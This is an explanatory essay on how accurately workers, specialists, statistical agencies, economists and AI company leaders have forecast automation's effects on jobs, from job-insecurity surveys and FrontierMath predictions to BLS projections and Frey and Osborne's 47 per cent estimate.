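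Several tests suggest that people meant what they said. *Job Insecurity and Wages* (Campbell, Carruth and colleagues, 2007) found that British workers' fears of unemployment predicted later unemployment even after accounting for their circumstances, and that men with strong fears had slower wage growth. Hendren found that when married people put their chance of losing a job above 50 per cent, their spouses were about 2 percentage points more likely to start work than the spouses of people who answered zero. That was a large difference, since only 3.9 per cent of spouses started work in a typical period. *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances* (Pettinicchi and Vellekoop, 2019) found that workers who expected to lose their jobs bought cheaper cars.

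Workers' knowledge of their own job risk also makes it hard to sell them unemployment insurance. Hendren describes a company that began selling private unemployment insurance in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Industry consultants explained that customers knew their own risk better than the insurer did, so those most likely to lose their jobs were the most likely to buy. Hendren estimated that insurers would have to charge several times the expected payout to make a profit, more than workers would pay.

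Part of the exaggeration may come from careless answers, which push the average up because nobody can give a chance below zero. Suppose 100 workers each face a 3 per cent risk, and 80 say so while the other 20 say 50 per cent because they have no idea. The average answer is about 12 per cent, although no one is especially afraid. Dickerson and Green found many answers at exactly 50 per cent in both countries, which fits this explanation. In 5.3 per cent of Australian cases, the stated chances of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100 per cent.

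Dickerson and Green also found little evidence for two explanations that would make workers' predictions look more accurate. One was that frightened workers quit before they could be dismissed, but those who feared job loss were only slightly more likely to quit. The other was that workers were right about the danger and wrong about the date. Only a further 1.9 per cent of workers lost their jobs in the second year, and they were not the ones who had been most afraid.

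Workers were too optimistic about what would happen after they lost a job. Among Germans who lost one, fewer than half of those who had said it would be easy to find an equally good job had found one a year later. Nearly one in five of those who had said it would be almost impossible had also found one. Workers whose skills a machine has taken over would probably find it even harder.

In most of these studies, people overestimated the danger to their own jobs, at least over a year or two. This goes against the usual reading of the self-other gap, which is that people underestimate the danger to themselves. If the same pattern applies to AI, the larger error may be in what they believe about everyone else.

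### What a question about next year leaves out

People can predict next year's job loss partly because they can see warning signs, such as falling orders, a lost contract or a manager who has stopped returning calls. These signs help little in predicting job loss over the next ten years, which depends on prices, customers and machines that nobody has built yet. The survey questions also cover job loss from any cause, and most causes have nothing to do with technology.

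Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) reconstructed Americans' expectations back to 1978 and found that even short-term expectations of job loss lagged behind changes in the actual risk. Longer-term expectations seem to be worse. According to a Newsday commentary, Americans' average estimate of their chance of losing a job within five years has tended to peak when employment was about to recover, apparently because people expected the recession they had just lived through to continue.

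An occupation can also shrink a great deal without many people losing their jobs. The number of American medical transcription jobs fell by an average of 5.3 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025, and the workforce was already ageing. In Hendren's sample, whose average age was 56, 5.3 per cent of workers retired each year. If transcriptionists retired at the same rate and employers replaced none of them, the occupation could have more than halved without any dismissals. Some transcriptionists certainly did lose their jobs, but many could have correctly answered every year that they had "no chance" of losing theirs, even as the occupation shrank.

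Something similar may be happening with AI. The latest version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares American occupations by how much their exposure to AI, meaning AI's ability to do their work, has grown. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation of growth in exposure. Among young workers without a degree, the fall was about 10 per cent. The losses were mainly in clerical and customer-facing jobs. But unemployment among young people in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more. Surveys of people who already have these jobs cannot detect this because they leave out those who were never hired.

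### Fears of AI and what has happened so far

Employers' forecasts about AI cover shorter periods than workers' do, and one can already be checked. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of the people it surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's staff over the next year, but only 14 per cent of those surveyed in 2026 reported a reduction. The comparison is rough because the two surveys may have reached different organisations. The share expecting a cut in the coming year rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

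The closest test of workers' expectations is a study by Hartley and colleagues, who surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. They then compared job advertisements and moves from work into unemployment in occupations more and less exposed to AI as its use spread. Advertisements fell slightly more in the more exposed occupations and moves into unemployment rose slightly more, but neither difference was large enough to distinguish from chance. The researchers concluded that workers' fears had not come true, and that the data ruled out anything close to mass displacement.

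That conclusion is fair for the period they studied, but it does not yet show whether the workers' forecast was right. Workers estimated their chance of losing their job within two years. The researchers first asked this in about March 2025, and only of people who used AI at work. They did not ask everyone until March 2026, so the average of 20 per cent covers the two years to March 2028. They also compared occupations rather than following individual respondents, so they could not tell whether the workers who were most afraid were the ones who lost their jobs.

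Workers' fears may still reflect some inside knowledge. People in more exposed occupations put the chance at 21 per cent on average, compared with 16 per cent in less exposed ones. Within the same broad occupation, using AI for an extra ten hours a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The most fearful users were more likely to give AI technical tasks, such as programming and design, while the less fearful used it more for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central part of their job.

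In the Boston Fed's results, workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had a 6 per cent chance of being worried about their jobs, about the same as those who strongly disagreed. Those who neither agreed nor disagreed had a 21 per cent chance. Radiologists who knew more about AI were also less afraid of it. Workers who use AI heavily may learn what it can do, and those who succeed with it may feel valuable to their employers. They could be wrong about their value, since transcriptionists who became faster also lost work.

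If workers exaggerate the risk of losing their jobs to AI as much as they exaggerate other risks of job loss, the average of 20 per cent is much too high. In the closest comparison, Dickerson and Green's German sample, workers put their chance of losing their jobs within two years at 21.4 per cent on average, and 9.7 per cent lost them. But those workers were judging familiar risks, such as recessions and expiring contracts, which they had often seen affect colleagues. Few workers have yet seen a colleague lose a job to AI, so they could be exaggerating more, or they could be underestimating a risk that is growing quickly. The first two-year forecasts, made by AI users surveyed in early 2025, can be checked in about March 2027.

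## Specialists predicting when AI would match them

Hartley and colleagues asked workers whether they would lose their jobs to AI. Other researchers have asked specialists when a machine would be able to do their work. These forecasts concern capability, so a test can often settle them long before employers or customers react, and many have become testable since 2024. AI researchers, mathematicians and virologists mostly expected AI to take longer than it did. Software developers made the opposite mistake, crediting their tools with savings that the tools did not deliver.

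### AI researchers and their own job

The longest series of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered, 15 per cent of those the survey reached. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider only what was feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

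| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates for the two should be close, yet in all three surveys the 50 per cent date for occupations is more than 60 years after the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

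The surveys also asked about four occupations. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, but AI researchers only around the end of the century. By 2023 the date for AI researchers had moved earlier and the other three had moved later, but the date for AI researchers was still the latest of the four. It was also later than 2047, the year by which other respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task, including AI research. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. In one version of the survey, about one in ten skipped the question about AI researchers, more than skipped any other question.

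In a preprint of the same study, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), respondents expected a machine to be able to replicate a published machine-learning paper by about 2035, and to research and write a good one by about 2042.

None of these dates has arrived, but there is now evidence on how much of the work machines can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Public models reached about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

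The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed METR its internal benchmark scores and training data and let it interview staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

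Outsiders cannot fully check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public that autumn, and it gains if investors think its research is speeding up. However, the finding could also attract regulators. METR is not quite neutral, since it studies the dangers of AI. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

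In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see its redacted parts. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, with no extra computing power, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves quickly.

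Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement between this figure and Cotra's estimate is less impressive than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and a different weight for computing power would change it a lot. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of models provided little evidence, partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

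Even a tenfold speed-up leaves people doing some of the work, and METR found tasks that models still do badly. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

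The forecast that AI researchers would be hard to replace has therefore not failed yet. Respondents' ranking of the four occupations looks much worse. Software now does a large share of AI research at the leading companies, while no machine operates on patients without a surgeon. AI companies also had an obvious reason to automate their own research early, and one might have expected people in the field to notice it.

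### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI published it in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2 per cent, and asked leading mathematicians about the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, thought that getting even one right was well beyond the AI of the time.

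In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the collection. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following spring, it solved only about 10 per cent. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI.

These scores do not quite refute the two mathematicians' predictions. They had commented on some of the hardest problems, and the models may have solved mostly easier ones. After a year, models still failed on more than half of the collection. Tao's "several years" is also too vague to test, because he did not say what share of the problems a model would have to solve.

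The results of 2026 fit the forecast less well, because AI began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and its model had worked on most of them from a single prompt. In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

AI researchers' forecasts were further off than the mathematicians'. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by about 2045. They gave the same odds of a machine solving a long-unsolved problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. The survey required the machine to work without further human input, a condition the October results match better. Measured against either result, the forecast was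 more than twenty years too late.

### Virologists and a laboratory test

In the winter of 2024–25 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio wrote to measure how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work. Most people in both groups gave dates after 2030.

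OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. It answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly, while individual virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Most of the forecasts were therefore at least five years too late. Some of that error was about how good existing models were, rather than how fast they would improve, because SecureBio had not yet published any scores when the forecasters answered.

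### Software developers and their tools

A METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), shows an error in the other direction. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

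| | Time for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

Even after finishing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them time. Their estimates were much closer than those of the economists and machine-learning experts, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but all three groups estimated a speedup when AI had slowed the work down.

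METR's estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a range from 2 to 39 per cent that barely excludes no effect. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, allowed for large differences between cases and put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 per cent. The trial also studied experts working on code they knew very well, where an assistant has least to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help.

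METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18 per cent and the newcomers' by 4 per cent, though both margins of error included zero. METR considers the figures too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

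If the true saving is larger than 18 per cent, the developers' original forecast of 24 per cent may have come true about a year after they made it, though they meant it to describe the tools they already had.

Because METR had trouble finding people willing to work without AI, it has since compared models with each other. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. The pilot cannot show how long either group would have needed without AI.

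### Specialists and generalists on the same questions

In the virology study, superforecasters did no better than the specialists. They had no laboratory skills to defend, but they also expected that AI would not match virologists on the test until after 2030. This suggests that the specialists' error was not due to their profession.

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the same institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists to estimate the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Both groups thought it unlikely, with the superforecasters giving it 2.3 per cent on average and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

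A third group did much better. At the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, asked its readers to forecast AI's scores a year later, and 421 people answered. They were more familiar with AI than the superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with it, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results.

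| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

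The group's predictions were too low on two tests, too high on one and almost exactly right on two. Readers who expected machines to do everything by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

The comparison favors the survey respondents, who had several advantages over Tao and Gowers. They were forecasting only one year ahead, the survey gave them the latest scores, and those who answered after o3 came out knew that the FrontierMath score had jumped. They also had to give a number, which forced them to think about the rate of improvement. Much of the difference between their forecasts and the specialists' may come from what each group was asked rather than from who was better at forecasting.

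### Why specialists missed

One common explanation is that specialists do not know enough about AI. This may be true of some of the virologists, but AI researchers made some of the largest errors, and the machine-learning experts in METR's trial were less accurate than the developers. Even professional AI forecasters struggle. Cotra came third among the 421 readers, then forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would probably be between 15 and 40 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR's highest figure was 27 hours, well within the forecast range. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra may have been wrong to abandon the forecast.

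The evidence better supports a narrower version of the explanation, that many forecasters did not know the latest results or did not extend the trend. Epoch AI read the reasons readers gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that some had only noted that the test was hard. Some also expected AI companies not to publish good scores, for fear that people would see their models as dangerous.

Specialists' knowledge of the hard parts of their work could also mislead them. Mathematicians know that much of their job is choosing a good question, and AI researchers know that much depends on judging which experiment to run. METR's results on judgement suggest that they were right about where the difficulty lies. But a test needs answers that someone can mark, so it usually leaves those parts out, and a specialist who has them in mind will expect a machine to take longer to pass than it does. This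 probably explains some of the error, but not why the forecasts of superforecasters, who knew little about the hard parts, were just as late.

The choice of questions matters too. Benchmark writers pick problems that current models fail, which makes forecasting low scores look sensible, and then companies train their models to do well on the benchmark. Epoch AI notes that some companies employ staff to raise their scores on SWE-bench. A record made up of such questions will contain many forecasts that were too late and few like Hinton's, which named something AI seemed about to do.

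The AI Impacts surveys are a partial check on this, because they kept asking about the same tasks whether or not machines could already do them. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates by 2023. By their own later judgement, respondents had been too optimistic in 2016 about much of what machines would soon do, so they were not uniformly slow to believe in AI. However, the predicted date for their own occupation moved earlier.

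That exception is the best evidence for pride. AI researchers, the people best placed to see their own job changing, expected it to be automated last of the four occupations. Yet in 2023 they moved that date earlier by more than they moved the others. Among those who had to name a year, the average date for AI researchers was about 22 years earlier than in 2022, while the date for surgeons moved by about six years and the date for truck drivers hardly at all. People protecting their self-respect would probably have been slower to change their minds. Pride also doesn't explain why developers expected a machine to do more of their work than it did. A fair test would be to ask surgeons to date the same four occupations and see whether they put surgery last.

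The developers may have erred for a simpler reason. They had chosen to use the tool, and they noticed its speed and the typing it spared them more than the time they spent checking and correcting its code. Virologists and mathematicians were judging a machine they had mostly not yet seen do the work. This would explain why specialists can overrate today's tool and underrate the one that arrives two years later.

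### What a missed date means for jobs

When a machine passes a test years before specialists expected, it does not necessarily mean they will lose their jobs that many years sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a newcomer with no knowledge of the project, while an experienced employee knows the code and the customers and works much faster. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence about other work. They also have clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. Models did worse when METR's staff judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

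Programmers can take no comfort from the second reason, since METR's tasks come from their own field, but those who have worked on one project for years can still take some from the first.

A test score can be a poor guide to how much people will use AI. AI Digest's readers forecast the FrontierMath score to within one percentage point, but they expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion, almost twice as much.

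Anthropic's staffing suggests that AI capability and employment can rise together. Cotra estimates that its researchers work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, but assumes the company is still adding researchers at about its old rate. A company with more ideas than time has reason to hire when each researcher gets more done. That may change if AI takes over the judgement that METR found lacking, because researchers would then have less to add.

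Getting the date wrong undermines any reassurance based on the forecast. A student who began a five-year doctorate in mathematics in 2023 could have read that machines would probably not prove theorems for the top journals until about 2045, when she would be in mid-career. She will graduate in 2028 into a field where machines already prove some theorems of that standard. Universities may still employ as many mathematicians, since they also pay them to teach, but she cannot count on machines being unable to do the research.

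## Forecasters outside the occupation: statistical agencies, economists and AI companies

The virologists' error was easier to judge because superforecasters had answered the same question. Judging the other professions' errors requires a similar comparison with people outside the occupation. Government statisticians, academics, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have all forecast how machines will affect other people's work, and some of those forecasts are old enough to check.

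### How the US government projects jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for more than 800 occupations. Its *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes the six steps its economists follow. They first estimate how many people will be working or looking for work, then use a model of the whole economy to estimate total output. They divide that output among the goods and services that households, firms, governments and foreigners will buy, and work out how much each industry must produce to supply them. From each industry's output they estimate its jobs. Finally, they split those jobs among occupations, based on research, expert interviews and past trends.

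Economists make most of their judgements about a particular machine at the last step, when they estimate each occupation's share of an industry's jobs. Suppose an industry has a million jobs, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, are for clerks. If the economists expect the industry to grow by 10 per cent, to 1.1 million jobs, but software to cut the clerks' share to 1.6 per cent, they will project 17,600 clerks.

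The Bureau's model of the economy always reaches full employment in the final year of a projection, so the Bureau cannot project mass unemployment, whatever its economists think of the technology. It can only project that jobs will move from one occupation to another.

### How accurate the official projections have been

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares its projections with a naive forecast, which assumes that every occupation will keep its present share of all jobs. It takes the gap between the forecast share and the actual share for each occupation and adds up the gaps. A smaller total means a better forecast. The table combines the Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 and for 2012–22 with its published results for 2008–18.

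| Period | Growth in all jobs, projected | Growth in all jobs, actual | Total error, Bureau | Total error, naive forecast | Occupations where the Bureau was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 of 737 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 432 of 748 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 of 820 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics beat the naive forecast each time, but its error was only 4 to 7 per cent smaller. It did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 figures, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*.

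The Bureau also reports that it was right 77 to 86 per cent of the time about whether employment would grow or shrink. That is a modest achievement, because most occupations grow when the economy does. Between 2014 and 2024, 18 of the 22 major occupational groups grew, so someone who forecast growth for all of them would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. For 2008–18 the Bureau checked whether it had identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy, and it was right 52 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

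The Bureau's projections were more useful for office and factory work, where machines have been cutting jobs for decades. Its error for both groups was smaller than the naive forecast's in all three periods, and for factory work in 2014–24 it was about a third as large. The Bureau did much worse than the naive forecast in healthcare support, where employment depends more on demand for care than on machines.

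Better methods have not obviously made the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections more accurate. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a review from inside the Bureau of 50 years of changes in procedure, found that it had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not improved. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that the Bureau often gets the direction right but underestimates, by a factor of two to three, how much the mix of jobs will change. For example, it projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 per cent, but it grew by 553 per cent.

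### Occupations that writers expected machines to replace

In July 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study of 28 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had named as vulnerable, including truck drivers, translators, cashiers and radiologists. It could compare its own projections for 2008–18 with the outcome for 26 of them. It had projected that employment in those 26 would grow by 7.8 per cent in total. Employment grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly faster than across all jobs. The bureau found little support for the idea that AI had speeded up job losses.

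The total was accurate because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. The Bureau projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 3 per cent, but it fell by 41 per cent. It projected 8 per cent growth in ticket and reservation agents, but their number fell by 21 per cent. It underestimated growth among translators, whose number rose by 49 per cent rather than the projected 22, and among warehouse and freight labourers, whose number rose by 28 per cent when the Bureau had expected a slight fall. Across the 26 occupations the average error was about 15 percentage points. The projections were therefore more useful to a government planning for the whole workforce than to a student choosing an occupation.

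The study's data mostly end in 2019, and it appeared four months before ChatGPT, so it cannot show the effects of newer AI. It also compares actual job numbers with earlier trends, not with what would have happened without the technology, so it can miss job losses like those among translators. Its one dated forecast, that AI would still be far from replacing radiologists by 2026, was correct.

### What the latest official projections assume

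The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that the number of American jobs will grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035. It expects office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4 per cent, or about 752,000, and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent. The Bureau assumes that productivity will grow much as it has in the past, because it has no data on how AI might affect different industries. It warns that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

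The projections therefore cannot be evidence that AI will have only a modest effect on jobs, because the Bureau assumed something close to that. The radiologists' projection for 2055 has a similar weakness.

The Bureau now also sorts occupations into four levels of exposure to AI to help people choose careers. It stresses in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high level is not a forecast of job losses. Two of the five sources for the categories come from researchers at Anthropic and Microsoft, who measured how people use their companies' own AI products. Companies with a stake in AI therefore supply some of the Bureau's evidence, but they do not produce its forecast.

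### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The most famous academic forecast came from Oxford in 2013, when the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland reconstructed how they reached that figure in *Behind the headline number* (2019).

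Frey and Osborne used descriptions of 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. They picked 70 whose future they felt confident about. At a workshop with a group of machine-learning experts, they judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of these occupations, given enough data. They labelled 37 as fully automatable and 33 as not.

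They then looked for traits that might make a job hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion, caring for others and manual dexterity, and chose nine scores from the database to represent them. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the nine scores, and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation. They classed any occupation at 70 per cent or above as high risk, along with everyone working in it.

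The percentage depends heavily on that cut-off. When Coelli and Borland repeated the last step, 64 per cent of workers were at high risk with a cut-off of 50 per cent, and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 90 per cent. They also doubted some of the labels, such as the workshop's marking of accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising on the design of financial systems. The model also gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had described dexterity as an obstacle to automation.

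Other researchers used different methods and put only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, asked 35 Austrian experts about 100 occupations and concluded that most of the difference comes from the choice of model. For example, if 55 per cent of experts think a machine could do each of ten jobs, a researcher who labels each job by majority vote will mark all ten as automatable, while one who uses the same opinions but keeps the 55 per cent will find none above a 70 per cent cut-off.

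### Testing the 47 per cent against later employment

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Occupations rated certain to be automatable grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than those rated safe. But economists already had a simpler rule, that computers replace routine work. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for whether a job was routine and whether it was mental or manual, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent, while other kinds of work grew by 11 or 12 per cent. The number of personal care aides nearly doubled, although Frey and Osborne had rated them at high risk.

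Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would take. They forecast what machines would be able to do within "a decade or two" of 2013, a period that runs to about 2033. But many readers took the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses, and by that standard it has done badly so far. Employment would have to fall by about a quarter every decade for 47 per cent of jobs to disappear in twenty years. The Bureau's 2022 study found that only 15 per cent of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and those occupations held 9 per cent of jobs in 1999.

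In *Predicting Job Automation* (2024), Sampson compared workers' answers to a question in the government database, "How automated is your current job?", which they rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison covered answers from around 2010 and later ones for 397 occupations. Workers rated their jobs as less automated than before in 243 occupations and more automated in 151. The average rating fell by 0.12 points.

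This probably does not mean that machines were doing less of the work. When a machine takes over a task completely, workers may stop counting it as part of the job, and what remains will seem less automated. Workers may also judge automation by the standards of their own time. Scores tended to fall in the occupations that started with the highest ones, which could partly be chance, since each score came from about 30 people on average. The test is weak evidence against Frey and Osborne, but it shows that automation is hard to measure even after the fact.

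### AI experts and the public label the same jobs

In early 2017 the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh asked much larger groups about the same 70 occupations. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) surveyed researchers from leading AI and robotics conferences and readers of The Conversation, a news website written mostly by academics. They judged which occupations were at risk in the next two decades and estimated when a computer would be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person.

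| Group | Occupations at risk, average (of 70) | 10% chance of such a computer | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts (101) | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts (200) | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers (about 500) | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Frey and Osborne's workshop | 37 | not asked | not asked | not asked |

Coelli and Borland suspected that technology experts overrate the effects of their own field. Walsh's results suggest the opposite, since both groups of experts expected less automation than the readers did. Researchers have reason to be cautious, because funding for AI has collapsed before when results fell short of public expectations, and Walsh warned against repeating that. The readers were also unrepresentative of the public, since most had degrees and they had just read an article about an AI beating top poker players that also described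 Frey and Osborne's study.

Nobody can check these predicted dates yet, but experts' forecasts have since moved closer to the readers'. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, a harder test than Walsh's. The readers' greater alarm about capability now looks more sensible than the experts' caution, although many readers may have been repeating what they had just read.

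### What the heads of AI companies have forecast

AI companies sell automation technology, so their leaders are interested parties too. Some of these leaders have forecast a shortage of jobs, whereas supporters of digital court recording, who also had a substitute to promote, forecast a shortage of workers.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 forecasts by heads of AI companies. In a May interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became much richer. Amodei also said in the May interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He repeated that range in a January 2026 essay, so it is unclear whether the period ends in 2030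 or 2031. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office professionals within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027.

Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. Altman gave no date. Amodei's unemployment figure is easy to check, but "entry-level white-collar job" is not an official category, and he said only that the loss "could" happen. Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, so it could be right even if every lawyer kept their job.

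In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By September that was far from true of programmers in general, though in October he said it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. He had therefore been about right on what the software could do in the best-prepared firms but, like radiology's forecasters in 2016, wrong on how quickly others would adopt it.

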